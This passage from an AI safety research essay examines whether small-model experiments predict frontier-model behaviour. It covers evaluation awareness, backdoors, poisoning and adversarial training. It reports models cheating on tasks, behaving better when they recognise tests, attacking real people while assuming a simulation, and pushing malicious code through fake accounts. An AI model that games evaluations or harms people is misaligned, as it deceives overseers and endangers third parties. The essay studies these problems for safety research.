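Frontier models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure alone doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that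 it acted differently as a result.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. A change this fast suggests that evaluation awareness depends on training methods as well as model size. People who read a model's reasoning may also underestimate its awareness, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always put its thoughts about being tested into words.

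### Could adversarial training teach good behaviour only in tests?

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse disguised harmful requests that it used to comply with. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general, or only when the conversation looks like a test. If it recognises 95 of every 100 training attacks as tests, it would refuse those 95 either way, so training would penalise the narrower behaviour only on the other five.

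A small model that can't recognise tests can't learn to behave well only in tests. An experiment on such a model could therefore succeed for reasons that don't apply to a frontier model, even if the training recipe, the attacks and the measured attack success rate were the same. A frontier model could learn to behave well only in tests without planning to deceive anyone, because training could tie its refusals to features that all the training attacks share.

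Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested already improves some models' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% after the researcher added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a few days' work and this comparison used a single environment.

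Evidence from another Claude model supports the same conclusion. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one of the model's internal representations of being tested led to moderately more misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other such representations, or random directions, had much smaller effects. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment evaluation results.

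Awareness can also make test results look worse than real behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured moved its success rate strongly in one direction, and an incorrect description moved it in the other.

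During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and the belief that nothing was real seems to have encouraged it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

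Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Test awareness creates the same uncertainty about adversarial training.

These studies concern cheating, hacking and agent behavior, and none isolates the effect of adversarial training. *Sleeper Agents* does include adversarial training, but its models respond to a trigger that the researchers planted. A direct experiment would adversarially train several sizes of one model family, then attack each model with matched requests, half resembling tests and half resembling ordinary use. If the gap between the two attack success rates grew with training, and grew most in the larger models, it would suggest that adversarial training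 teaches models the narrower lesson of resisting attacks that look like tests.

### Why some findings held and others changed

Poisoning and emergent misalignment both concern what a model learns from training on certain examples. Even a very small model can write gibberish or give bad advice, so lack of ability doesn't hide the effect. The other findings depend on skills such as learning from a long prompt, recognising an exact trigger or noticing a test. These skills can improve with size or between generations of models, so the capability confound applies to those findings.

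Researchers usually learn more from finding a fault in a small model than from failing to find one. A backdoor that resists removal in an 8-billion-parameter model proves that such resistance is possible, while removing a backdoor from a 0.5-billion-parameter model is little evidence that the same would work on a frontier model. But a fault found in a small model may not persist in a larger one. In the Llama replication, a backdoor survived every removal attempt at 8 billion parameters, but pirate training removed its counterpart at 70 billion.

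The poisoning experiments were also better controlled than the sleeper-agent replications. Souly and colleagues trained every combination three times, increased the clean data in proportion to model size and changed one condition at a time. The sleeper-agent replications used fewer models and changed several conditions at once. Poisoning may look more stable across model sizes partly because researchers measured it better. These findings were also well known and attracted follow-up work, so they can't show how often small-model results generally hold on larger models.

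### Is it worth studying small models?

Supporters of small-model research value the number of experiments it allows. The poisoning study needed 72 separate pretraining runs, which would be too expensive for anyone to do with frontier models. Turner and colleagues present their small misaligned models as groundwork for understanding and reducing misalignment in other systems. Chaudhary and colleagues go further, claiming that their power law allows forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger models. But they acknowledge that closed weights and mixture-of-experts designs make the pattern hard to check in the most advanced systems.

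Manek's results weaken the case for such forecasts, but only a model family with many small and medium sizes could have revealed the problem. This is a reason to test more models, since an irregular pattern can look smooth when each family has only two sizes. Souly and colleagues also extrapolate, arguing that larger models will become increasingly easy to poison. Their range of model sizes and amounts of data supports this claim better than a single small model would, but it meets only some of the conditions for a trustworthy extrapolation.

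After the Llama replication, its researchers concluded that model organisms are messier than they had expected. They urge others to vary the optimiser, training data and starting model before trusting a result. They don't argue that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on its models too. Outsiders can't check this prediction because Anthropic's models are closed.

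Findings from experiments on large models still have to generalise from tests to real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that every measure of evaluation awareness eventually has to be checked against behaviour in real use. This applies to probes and written reasoning as well as behavioural tests. A developer who adversarially trains the frontier model itself doesn't have to extrapolate from a small model to a large one, but still has to judge from tests how the model will behave outside them.
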